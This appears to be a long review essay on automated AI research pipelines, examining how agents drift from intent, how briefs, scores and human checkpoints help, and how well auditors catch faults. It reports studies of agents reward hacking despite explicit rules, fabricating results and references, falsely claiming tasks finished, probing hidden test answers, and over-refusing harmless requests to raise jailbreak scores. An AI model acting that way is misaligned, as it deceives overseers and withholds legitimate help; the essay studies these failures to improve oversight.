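The four sets of runs differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show which features of a score matter. But Chen and colleagues tested the effect of using several benchmarks by having a team of agents work on prompt injection with only one. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two others that the agents would normally have had to improve, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

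They repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get a model to comply. Three teams of eight agents each worked with a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average on tests the teams had not used. On two of the benchmarks, the easiest way to score well was to refuse far more requests. Methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80% and 95% of the gap on those benchmarks, compared with 29% and 43% for methods that passed. One resulting model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum was 58%.

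The same kind of agent produced general improvements when given several benchmarks and narrow tricks when given only one. Each benchmark can be imperfect, as long as a trick that works on one fails on another. The Amazon team had less success when it added criteria, partly because the new ones conflicted with the old one. Several benchmarks for the same behaviour can all improve together, but when criteria conflict, somebody has to decide how much of each they want, and the agent had no basis for deciding.

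How far the agents push the score may matter as well. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method reduced the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method's rating of 5.4 was slightly better than the winner's 5.7, a difference well within the noise. They tested only four methods for each failure and treat the pattern as an open question. If it holds, much of the agents' later effort raised the score without making the models noticeably safer.

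The agents took the easiest way left to raise the score. In Anthropic's second study, that was usually to improve the model's behaviour, because the evaluator blocked many alternatives. In the blog-post project it was to resubmit the same text, and with the book codes it was to enlarge the codebook. The easiest way can also change during a run, as it did for the worker that did real research until it neared the top of the leaderboard, where only noise separated it from a higher score.

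A trial run can reveal some of this in advance. Arcadia Impact found that repeated runs of the same task arrived at the same strategies and the same failures, even when the number of workers or the Claude model changed. Someone planning a week-long search could run it for a day, read what the agents did and correct the scoring before the full launch. But one trial would not be enough, because in the weak-to-strong study the agents found new shortcuts each time the researchers closed the old ones.

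## Does a more careful brief at launch close the gap?

A natural reply is that the people who launched these runs specified them badly. An agent that enlarges a codebook until the categories are useless should have been scored on category size, and the developer of a plant classifier that ignores poison should have mentioned poison. On this view, a launch can preserve intent if the person writes the brief carefully enough.

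A more careful brief can narrow the gap. In the trading experiments, clearer instructions reduced goal drift. Before a run starts, a person can suggest where to search, choose a better way to score results, or describe in more detail what they want. Researchers have tested all three, but many of the tests measure whether the agents scored higher, and a higher-scoring result isn't necessarily closer to what the person wanted.

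### Suggesting a direction

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. In the other, the agents chose their own directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. It also kept trying a wider range of methods, while the undirected agents soon converged on a few, such as having the student model learn from its own answers.

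Agents did worse when they were given more precise guidance. During development, the researchers tried a fixed workflow in which agents proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained in full and analysed the result. Agents without a prescribed workflow did better because they could check a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before committing to full training. Agents also scored much worse when the researchers gave them a large pool of specific ideas. Many of the ideas sounded reasonable but failed in practice, and the pool leaned heavily towards a few directions.

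Wen and colleagues did not validate these last two findings at full scale, and the result for vague directions comes from one team of each kind. Claude wrote the ready-made ideas, so their failure is weak evidence about guidance from people.

In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a safety researcher's written idea with 30 runs that had no such idea, on the same seven alignment failures. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but they could abandon it if, after a fair trial, something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. All the agents could read the same survey of earlier research, so the comparison isolates the effect of a person choosing the starting point.

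For jailbreaks, the researchers also gave some teams five different human ideas, one per agent. These teams did no better than teams that shared one idea or had none. Their proposals were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The researchers measured variety in bits, where 0 means that all recent proposals belong to one family of methods and 3 means that they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one idea at 1.5, but by the second half of the runs every type of team was near 0.4.

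Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, which may be true if the aim is the highest score. But a researcher who proposes a method often wants to know whether it works, and a run that drops it for a better-scoring one may not answer that question. Equal scores don't show how much of the human idea, if any, the final method kept. The loss of variety suggests that at least some of the five ideas did not last long.

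Guidance lasted longer when the pipeline enforced it at every step. In two further runs, a language model rejected any proposal it did not rate as surprising enough, and agents had to submit another. The winning method's surprise score, on a scale of 1 to 100, rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Its benchmark score was as good as before or better. In the separate Petri audit, the more surprising method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The person would therefore have got the novelty they asked for without a reliable gain in safety.

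Suggestions in a brief can also have a lasting effect without a filter, as the five that people gave Safdar and Saadeldin's architecture agent did. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that an outside source of direction is necessary because the metric can't determine which line of research deserves more work. It proposes storing one researcher's taste in a form that the loop can consult whenever it chooses a direction. This could help with preferences the researcher has already expressed, but not with ones they have yet to form.

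### Choosing a better score

The geometric mean in the August study gives zero to a method that makes no progress on one benchmark, and it also discourages milder neglect. Suppose the developer of the garden-plant app tests networks on clear and on blurred photographs, and one network closes 90% of the gap to a perfect result on the clear ones but only 10% on the blurred ones. The ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is

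√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30

Another ten points on the clear photographs would raise the geometric mean only to 0.32, while the same gain on the blurred photographs would raise it to 0.42. An ordinary average would count the two improvements equally, so the search could keep working on whichever set was easier.

When agents worked on a single benchmark, their methods mostly failed to generalise. Chen and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on which benchmark a person picks, and that the effect of this choice is hard to predict before running the experiment. They therefore recommend using as many benchmarks as possible.

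Building this score took a lot of human work. For each candidate benchmark, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the reference answers were right, that the benchmark differed from the others in the set, and that it provoked the unwanted behaviour rather than confusing the model. Most of the human intent entered the pipeline through this work, and the good results on the hidden benchmarks suggest that the effort was worthwhile.

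The method works only for problems that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues list new and rare alignment failures as an unsolved difficulty, because agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist. Their check on general abilities covered three tests, so a method could still have damaged an untested ability. The plant developer could add test sets for blurred photographs and poisonous species, but would first have to think of them. If accuracy and speed conflict, as the Amazon team's criteria seemed to, the developer would also have to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

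### Filling in the details

Sometimes the person knows exactly what they want built, but their description leaves out a necessary detail. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 real cases in which somebody trying to implement a published method ran into such a gap and later found the answer. It adds 497 cases created by changing or removing one detail in a complete description. In one example, the description doesn't make clear what counts as an "activated parameter", so an implementer can't tell how large the baseline network should be.

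Supplying the missing detail helped a great deal. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol write code for 20 of the artificial cases, with and without it:

| Outcome | Without the missing detail | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The program ran | 70% | 95% |
| The program passed all its tests | 45% | 85% |
| The program implemented the detail as intended | 30% | 90% |

Someone who checked only whether the first set of programs ran would have accepted many that did something other than what the method required.

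In this experiment, however, the researchers told the model what was missing. Finding a gap was much harder. On the real cases, GPT-5.6-Sol did best of 13 models, but it correctly described the gap in only 40.5% of them, and in 16% when it also had to classify the gap. When asked whether descriptions were ready to implement, it approved 31% of the incomplete ones. It asked a useful question in 80.6% of cases when somebody had pointed out the gap, but in only 13.6% when it had to find the gap itself.

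So a developer who asks a model what their brief leaves out may get a helpful answer, but if the model names no gaps, the developer can't take that as a sign that the brief is complete. These cases were also easier than many real ones because each gap had a known answer. If a model asks how the app should treat two indistinguishable species, the developer may not have an answer yet.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, built a whole system around detailed specifications. It takes a research paper or a competition task and works as follows:

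1. A model extracts the text, formulas, tables and figures, and collects the passages that matter for implementation, keeping a record of where each came from.
2. A planning model turns these passages into a structured execution specification. This lists the algorithms, inputs, outputs, parameters, connections between components and evaluation measures. The model also writes a summary for people.
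3. A person can correct the summary before the system writes any code.
4. The planning model divides the work into subtasks, each with its own files and expected outputs, and cheaper models write the code.
5. The system runs the code and repairs only the parts that fail.

The main test was PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and are graded on thousands of small criteria. CLEAR scored 29.87 at an average cost of $7.91 per paper. When the planning model worked directly from the papers without a structured specification, the score fell to 24.14 and the cost rose to $10.08. On 22 machine-learning competitions, the specifications raised the number of medal-level results from 14 to 17. AiScientist, which ran 74 experiment cycles on its own, scored higher on PaperBench, with 33.73 at $12.20 per paper, but it used different language models.

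Liu and colleagues switched off the human review in every experiment, so the improvement came from organising information already in the papers. This helps a developer whose wishes are scattered through a long document, but it can't recover a wish that the document never mentions. If the planning model misreads a passage, every later step will work from the mistake. A human reviewer could catch both problems, but these experiments don't show whether one would.

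A longer specification doesn't necessarily make the result more correct, either. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) studied language models that converted database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, another database system, with either no specification or an 18-document one. The full specification raised the share of code that loaded without errors from 72% to 97.3%. But when the researchers compared the converted code's results with those of a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks were correct in both conditions.

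The models had often made the choices the specification required without seeing it, and when it required something different, they didn't always comply. They followed one rule 23% of the time when it was in a paragraph at the end, and 42% of the time when the same words were in the main table of decisions. Putting it in both places gave 34%, although repeated runs varied enough that small differences may be noise. The specification also included a principle that undecided questions should be flagged, not guessed at, but giving the models this principle made no measurable difference.

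This is consistent with the large gains Ma and colleagues found. They supplied the one fact an implementer lacked, while much of a long specification may repeat what a model would do anyway. Database conversion is also a different task from research, so the exact figures may not carry over.

Even a complete specification leaves open who decides whether the work meets it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most systems the specification is just text given to the same model that does the work, evaluates it and declares it finished. In the paper's tests, the share of tasks that agents claimed to have completed was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share the official evaluator confirmed. The paper proposes that agents should only be able to request completion, and that evidence from a separate, qualified source should determine whether the task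 is done.

### Telling the agent what the score is for

The developer could also explain that the score is only a proxy and ask the agent not to exploit it. A commenter on Arcadia Impact's account of its runs had tried this when asking Claude to write an algorithm that redraws an image as polygons while keeping it close to the original. Claude could submit each version for a score on a hidden set of validation images. The instructions explained that this score was only a proxy for the true goal of doing well on a separate hidden test. Claude still spent its last 13 submissions on variations of the same algorithm with different random seeds.

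This was a single run, and the instructions may have contributed by requiring 20 submissions before Claude could stop, since an agent that runs out of ideas after seven would still have to submit something. But Claude also never saw the test score, so all the feedback it got during the run rewarded improving the proxy.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy under controlled conditions. It gave seven agents small prediction tasks, with instructions modelled on Karpathy's loop. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on data the agents never saw. In one task, every row of data carried a label for its source, such as a particular user or device. The same sources appeared in the training data and the visible test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier values, which would be useless for a new source.

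In half the runs, the researchers added a rule that warned against such shortcuts, including this one. Reward hacking fell only from 60.2% of runs without the rule to 54% of runs with it. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

Without the rule, some of this behaviour can be read more charitably, because the agents were told to get the lowest error and nobody had told them that the source labels were off limits. That reading doesn't hold once the rule is in place. The agents also usually had the relevant knowledge. In most of the runs with reward hacking, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their own method, and submitted the result anyway.

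Prohibitions seem to work better when they name an obvious act. In a small pilot, Prasad and colleagues had agents improve a language model and removed four explicit rules, including one against training on the test data. The agents then cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four with the rules in place, though the runs differed in length and in the model being improved. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) let five models play puzzle games in which they could cheat, for example by opening a file containing the solution. An explicit ban reduced cheating in all five models but did not eliminate it. Most models also cheated more as the puzzles became harder. A ban that works during an easy trial run may therefore fail later, when honest progress has slowed.

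### Which gaps can a brief close?

A better brief helps most with decisions the person has already made. If the developer knows that the classifier must never call a poisonous plant edible, they should write that in the brief. They should also add an independent test that rejects any network that makes this mistake, because agents often broke written rules when doing so raised their score.

If the person wants only a result, Wen and colleagues' experience suggests that the brief should leave the agents free to choose their own steps. If the person wants a particular method, as in the project that lost its tree search, the brief has to describe that method closely enough that a substitute would count as a failure.

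Other gaps remain however long the developer works on the brief. A brief can't forbid shortcuts that nobody has foreseen, like those in the weak-to-strong study. People also form some wishes only when they see results, and a phone maker can change its hardware after the brief is written. The developer has no reliable way to tell when the brief is complete.

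## Can the person who launched a run tell afterwards what it did?

A person who was away during a run can still accept or reject its output. In an unattended pipeline, this is often their only remaining control, and it depends on whether they can see what happened. They usually come back to a score, a summary or a finished paper, all produced by the software they are trying to check.

Suppose the developer of the garden-plant app returns after a week to a report that the new classifier is 96% accurate. They may fail to see any of three things:

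- *The result is wrong.* The classifier is 90% accurate, and the agent invented the higher figure.
- *The result is right, but the agent reached it by forbidden means.* The classifier is 96% accurate because the agent trained it on outside photographs, which the brief prohibited.
- *The result is right, but it answers a different question.* The classifier is 96% accurate at naming a plant's family, and the developer wanted the species.

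Running the agent's test again would expose the invented figure, but in the other two cases it would give 96% again. The developer needs the code or the trace log to discover the outside photographs, and needs to compare the test with their original brief to notice the switch from species to family. The paper that Trehan and Chopra's pipeline published passed the conference's correctness checks and a code audit, although its question had changed during the run. The reviewers had no reason to object, since their job was to judge the paper and not whether it answered the original question.

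### What an auditor can detect from the paper

Luo and colleagues measured how much the logs and code help an auditor detect the four faults they had studied in AI-written research. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 examples, half with the fault and half without. They planted the faults that had rarely or never occurred naturally. For example, to create a case of training on test data, they changed the code to include the test set in the training set, then altered the logs to match.

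The auditor always received a description of the task, the finished paper and a set of rules for detecting one particular fault. In the second condition it also received the trace logs and the generated code. It then had to say whether the fault was present. These are its accuracy figures from the 2025 version of the study:

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
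| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting only flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the examples contained the fault, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the paper alone, the model reported a fault in 47% of the faulty examples and 44% of the clean ones, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. With the logs and code, it reported a fault in 78% of the faulty examples and 30% of the clean ones.

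Readers can't find most of these faults in a finished paper. If an agent runs ten experiments and writes up only the best, the paper looks the same as if it had run only one. Some faults in the study were especially hard to find because the researchers planted the data leaks in the code and logs, so the paper's text may have contained no trace of them. That makes the 45.5% unsurprising, but a developer who receives only a paper has the same difficulty.

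The 30% false alarm rate would matter a lot in practice, because any given fault probably occurs in fewer than half of runs. If a fault occurred in 100 runs out of 1,000, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 of them, but it would also flag about 270 of the 900 clean runs. A person would have to investigate every warning, and fewer than a quarter of them would be right.

The version of the study published in the journal PNAS in October 2026 added a fifth fault, which was replacing or altering the supplied data without saying so. Accuracy across all five faults was 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code. In both versions, the auditor knew which fault to look for. Luo and colleagues warn that the auditor may not detect faults that nobody has written rules for, or that leave no mark in the logs. The shortcuts that surprised Anthropic's researchers in the weak-to-strong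 study would have been in the first group.

An auditor can also miss what a report leaves out. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an automated auditor on structured research records with planted faults. The auditor caught all 23 claims that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 22% of "orphan" experiments, which aren't attached to any claim. An auditor that traces each claim back to its evidence can easily overlook orphan experiments, and these may well include a run's unfavourable results.

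These auditors were all language models, but people seem to struggle too, at least when someone has deliberately hidden the fault. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors distinguished sabotaged projects from unsabotaged ones with an AUC of about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

### Papers that look better than their experiments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews of agent-written papers alone with reviews of the same papers and their files. Their system, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent a computer science topic and short guidelines, then leaves it to find an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, for a total of 117 papers that cost about $9 each.

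An automated reviewer developed at Stanford scored every paper out of ten from the text alone. The three agents then also reviewed the papers, and could read but not change the code, logs and saved results. They had instructions to compare every number in the paper's tables with the results file. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper together with its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
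|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, paper and files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The Stanford reviewer gave an average score of 5.59 to a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to a sample it had rejected. Judged on the text alone, Claude Code's papers therefore looked about as good as ordinary submissions to a leading conference. This comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because the Stanford reviewer hardly separates good papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for the human reviewers. The human gap is inflated because those reviewers'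 scores helped decide which papers were accepted, but 0.25 is still a very small difference.

All three agents scored lower when the reviewers could see the files. This alone is weak evidence that the files lowered the scores, because the reviewers also changed. Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave them 5.69, a gap much larger than any of the drops in the table. Kimi Code gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2, which is higher than their score from the text alone.

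The human inspection is more convincing, because a number in a paper either matches the results file or it doesn't. It found three main failures:

- *Fabricated results.* The paper reports numbers that differ from the saved output, or describes parts of a method that don't exist in the code. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. In a Kimi Code paper on image recognition, the agent had written the benchmark results into the code in advance and added random variation to imitate separate runs. Zhang and colleagues also count false references here.
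- *Underpowered experiments.* The agent tests an idea on one small dataset, one model or one random seed when the claim needs more.
- *Plan/execution mismatch.* The agent's own plan lists a baseline or an ablation that it never runs.

Reviewers need different material to detect each kind of failure. A careful reader can often spot an underpowered experiment from the paper alone, and Codex frequently described its own work as a pilot study. A reviewer can detect fabrication by comparing the paper with the files. A missing baseline may not be visible in either, because an experiment that was never run leaves no code and the paper needn't mention it, so the reviewer has to see the plan.

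Access to the files also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will act on what is in them. The paper with 20 benchmarks instead of 87 scored 5.60 from reviewers who saw only its text and 5.33 from those who had its files, so the exaggeration lowered its score little, if at all. By contrast, a Kimi Code paper on privacy fell from 5.30 to zero, the score that the guidelines reserve for trivial, wrong or fabricated work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier experiment. Agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and language-model reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance.

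Codex's record shows that fabrication is not inevitable, but its rate was low partly because it attempted less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Someone who chose an agent only for its low fabrication rate might get accurate reports of experiments too small to answer their question.

### When people can't judge the answer

Better records help a reviewer who would recognise a fault on seeing it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that in some research people would not. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and their subject is a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. They assume that the agents are not sabotaging the work. Their argument goes as follows:

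1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Before anyone deploys the system, the assessment must show a low risk, and the estimate must be accurate.
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The assessment will therefore contain errors that nobody detects, whether people or agents do the work.
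4. Errors by agents are likely to be harder to detect than errors by people.
5. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Here, people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system.
6. Agents therefore have to perform these tasks well the first time. Training them on human approval won't achieve this, because approval doesn't show that an answer is correct.

The second premise covers only some of the tasks that lack clear criteria. People are very good at recognising a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to define exactly what makes something one. It is much harder to judge what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one. Researchers can't put the more capable model in a position to do serious damage and see what happens, so they must rely on proxies such as tests of honesty and decide how much these reveal.

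Researchers also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption about how such systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and misleads them all, the chance is 10%. Each study could be sound by its own standards and state its uncertainty correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat them as ten separate reasons for confidence.

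Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth premise. One is that training on human feedback selects for work that people approve of. If reviewers notice arithmetic mistakes but rarely question the choice of dataset, training will remove those mistakes and leave the badly chosen datasets. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of the same agent are likely to share blind spots, agents can produce more work than people can review properly, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

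Some of the premises are better supported than others. The history of science has plenty of evidence that experts can be wrong together for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light. The fourth premise is mostly a prediction. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Agents therefore often misreport their work when honest success is impossible, but a reviewer can catch this kind of error by running the code, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They don't report how many errors survive review in AI research compared with human research, which is the comparison needed to test the premise.

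The fifth premise limits the argument, which is strongest where the first visible failure is the one people needed to prevent. If the plant classifier is bad at recognising ferns, users will complain and the developer can replace it. But if it labels a poisonous plant as edible, people will find out only after someone has eaten one. In most machine-learning research, errors that reviewers miss waste time and money, so the argument is weaker there.

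### Tasks with an objective score

One reply is that much research doesn't depend on a reviewer judging a method plausible or elegant. Wen and colleagues call a task "outcome-gradable" if a measurement can settle how well a method works. In their weak-to-strong study, that measurement was the share of the performance gap recovered. They conclude that automated research on such tasks is already practical, and that the difficult part of alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

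Bowkis and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria. They question how much of safety research consists of such tasks. Even automated testing for bad behaviour, which looks well defined, requires deciding which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model does. They also expect agents to design their own measures eventually, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that used it.

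An objective score on protected data is a good defence against wrong results, because an agent can't improve it by writing a more convincing paper, but it is a poor defence against forbidden methods. On yes-or-no questions, Wen and colleagues' agents could find the correct answer to a test item by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score rose or fell. They did this for the five items they estimated they were least sure about.

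The run obtained correct answers, so the score could only go up. A reviewer would be more likely to discover what the run did from the submission record, which would include pairs of entries that differed in a single answer. But someone would have to read that record, and reading it seems unnecessary when an objective score is available.

The developer also cannot tell from the score whether it measures the right thing. If they accidentally supplied family names instead of species names as the correct labels, the pipeline would optimise accuracy on families and report that accuracy correctly. The developer still has to judge what to measure, although the objective score was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

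### How long checking takes

People can review a run afterwards only if checking takes much less time than doing the work. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them. This is the most encouraging evidence that a person who was away can catch up, and the methods they describe support it. Even a method they call alien is fairly easy to explain. It scores each training example on four measures, such as whether similar examples have the same label, and trains the student on the best half.

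However, this is only a remark, and they give no hours for either activity. They are also experts in the problem, and they were comparing the effort of checking a solution with that of inventing one. Finding out everything the agents did during 800 hours of work is a much larger job than checking a solution. A reviewer could fully understand the winning method and still not know whether the agents had chosen its random seed by repeatedly looking at the test score.

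Wen and colleagues' agents recorded their negative results and dead ends by default. The developer may therefore come back to a fuller account than a human colleague would have left, but finding time to read it is difficult. In the Arcadia Impact run that the researcher had wrongly judged a success, the workers' conversations contained evidence that it wasn't.

More output can also weaken the incentive to check it. In Liu and colleagues' model of peer review, a reviewer chooses between assessing papers carefully and looking quickly at superficial signs of quality. The quick look saves more total time as the number of papers grows, while the reviewer's personal benefit from being accurate stays the same. If it saves half an hour per paper, a reviewer with four papers saves two hours and one with a hundred saves fifty. Beyond some number of papers, the reviewer is better off taking the quick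 look, and authors then have more reason to produce work that merely looks good.

The numbers in their simulations are illustrative and don't come from real conferences. The model also fits a volunteer reviewer better than the plant developer, who bears the consequences of a bad classifier and so has more to gain from careful checking. But the developer also has more to check as the number of runs grows. If they launch ten runs instead of one, they have ten logs to read in the same amount of time.

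Wen and colleagues expect checking to get harder. They think agents that optimise only for the outcome will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and research will become a matter of raising a score without understanding why it rises. They suggest training agents to make their work easier for people to follow. Bowkis and colleagues' point about human approval applies here too, since training that rewards explanations people find clear could also reward ones that are clear but wrong.

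## Where should human checkpoints go, and do they work?

Since so much can go unnoticed in a finished run, the obvious alternative is to involve people while it is still going. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) divide the oversight of agents in scientific settings into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. A checkpoint where a person can only look is monitoring, while one where they can also change the plan, the code or the score allows steering. A simple calculation shows what adding more checkpoints can achieve.

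### One review or five

Suppose the pipeline for the garden-plant app has five stages: it writes a plan, assembles the photographs, searches for a network, trains the best one found and compresses it for phones. Each stage has a 10% chance of drifting from what the developer wants. A reviewer notices drift half the time and never objects to good work.

All five stages stay on course in 0.9⁵ = 59% of runs. A single review at the end rejects half of the runs that drift. If the reviewer instead checks each stage and has any problem they notice corrected before the next stage begins, the chance of uncorrected drift falls from 10% to 5% per stage, and 0.95⁵ = 77% of runs end up sound.

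| Review | Sound | Rejected | Drifted unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| One at the end, catching half | 59% | 20% | 20% |
| One per stage with correction, catching half | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| One at the end, catching 80% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| One per stage with correction, catching 80% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The extra checkpoints save work, because the developer repairs runs they would otherwise have thrown away. But the share of runs that drift unnoticed rises slightly. Only a better reviewer reduces that share much, and a better reviewer helps wherever the reviews take place.

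The calculation assumes that stages drift independently, that corrections always work, and that each review covers only the latest stage. If the reviewer also rechecked all earlier work each time, with an independent chance of noticing a problem at each check, unnoticed drift would fall to about 9%. That figure is optimistic for one person, who will often miss the same problem twice for the same reason, but more realistic if different people take turns.

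It also assumes that reviewers stay equally alert. If doing five reviews lowers the catch rate from 50% to 30%, 30% of runs drift unnoticed, more than with one careful review at the end. Corrections can also fail, as when Arcadia Impact's agents went back to resubmitting the same blog post.

### Approval between stages

The simplest checkpoint is a decision to continue or stop. The start-up Autoscience used this kind for Carl, a system that wrote machine-learning papers in 2025. At certain steps, people told Carl whether to continue but did not advise it on the research. People also checked the work of Zochi, a similar system from the company Intology, between its main stages. In the five-stage example, a checkpoint that can only stop a run leaves the share of sound runs at 59%, but it ends some of the bad runs before they use up the budget.

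*Automated Machine Learning Research via Agentic Exploration with Human Oversight* proposes that agents come up with new neural-network components on their own while people verify the evaluation. This should catch a false score, but a person who checks only the evaluation could still approve a valid result that doesn't answer the question they intended.

Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems Luo and colleagues examined for faults, has a co-pilot mode in which people give feedback during the work. According to Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, users can set how often they give feedback, and the system's developers report that human participation at each stage improves quality. Feedback can rescue a project that a stop signal would only end. Giving feedback is also much harder than stopping a project, because the person has to work out what is wrong and how to fix it.

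### Seven levels of involvement

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of checkpoint positions. Their system, AutoResearchClaw, goes from a topic to a finished paper in 23 stages, and they ran it on the same ten topics with seven levels of human involvement. A paper counted as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Mode | Where the person steps in | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Acceptable papers |
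|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | All six points in the Pre- and Post-Experiment modes | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
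| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

They conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full automation or approval of every step. Their acceptance rates, 87.5% for CoPilot and 25% for Full-Auto, exclude topics that produced no valid paper. Counting all ten topics, CoPilot succeeded on seven, Full-Auto on two, and Gate-Only and Step-by-Step on five each. The difference between seven and five could easily be chance. It is harder to attribute the gap in average scores to chance, since CoPilot scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step on the topics where both produced a paper.

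Early and late advice fixed different problems. On one topic, advice before the experiments cut an unmanageable design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. But a feasible design did not stop the system from making claims its results didn't support. Late advice could correct those claims but not supply evidence the experiments had failed to produce, which helps explain why Post-Experiment had the fewest valid papers.

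No live person took part in these tests. The researchers wrote the expert advice in advance and gave each mode the same advice at the stages it covered. The results therefore show what good advice can do at different stages, but not whether a busy or tired person would think of it. Step-by-Step received the same advice as CoPilot at the six important stages, plus approvals elsewhere, yet did worse. Liu and colleagues think the empty approvals added noise. If so, routine approvals can harm a run as well as waste the reviewer's time, but ten topics are too few to be sure.

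The advice helped on one topic, which was to compare cross-validation strategies, or ways of splitting a small dataset to estimate how well a model will do on new data. In Full-Auto mode, all eight strategies had exactly zero error in their estimates. The software that checks a paper's numbers against the experiment records accepted the zeros because they were real measurements, but they could not show which strategy was better. In CoPilot mode, the scripted advice was to check that the strategies gave different results. The new experiment found differences, and the paper scored 8 instead of 4.

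Whoever wrote that instruction knew what could go wrong with this experiment, and the developer of the plant app would need similar knowledge to give equally useful advice. The two scores also aren't fully independent of the advice, because they came from the pipeline's own final quality check, one of the six points where the script intervened.

A separate test on 25 topics graded only the experiments and the analysis of their results. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto scored 0.596, so the gain was much smaller. The paper gives two different counts of CoPilot's interventions, 6 and 19, so it is hard to tell how much of a person's time the improvement would take.

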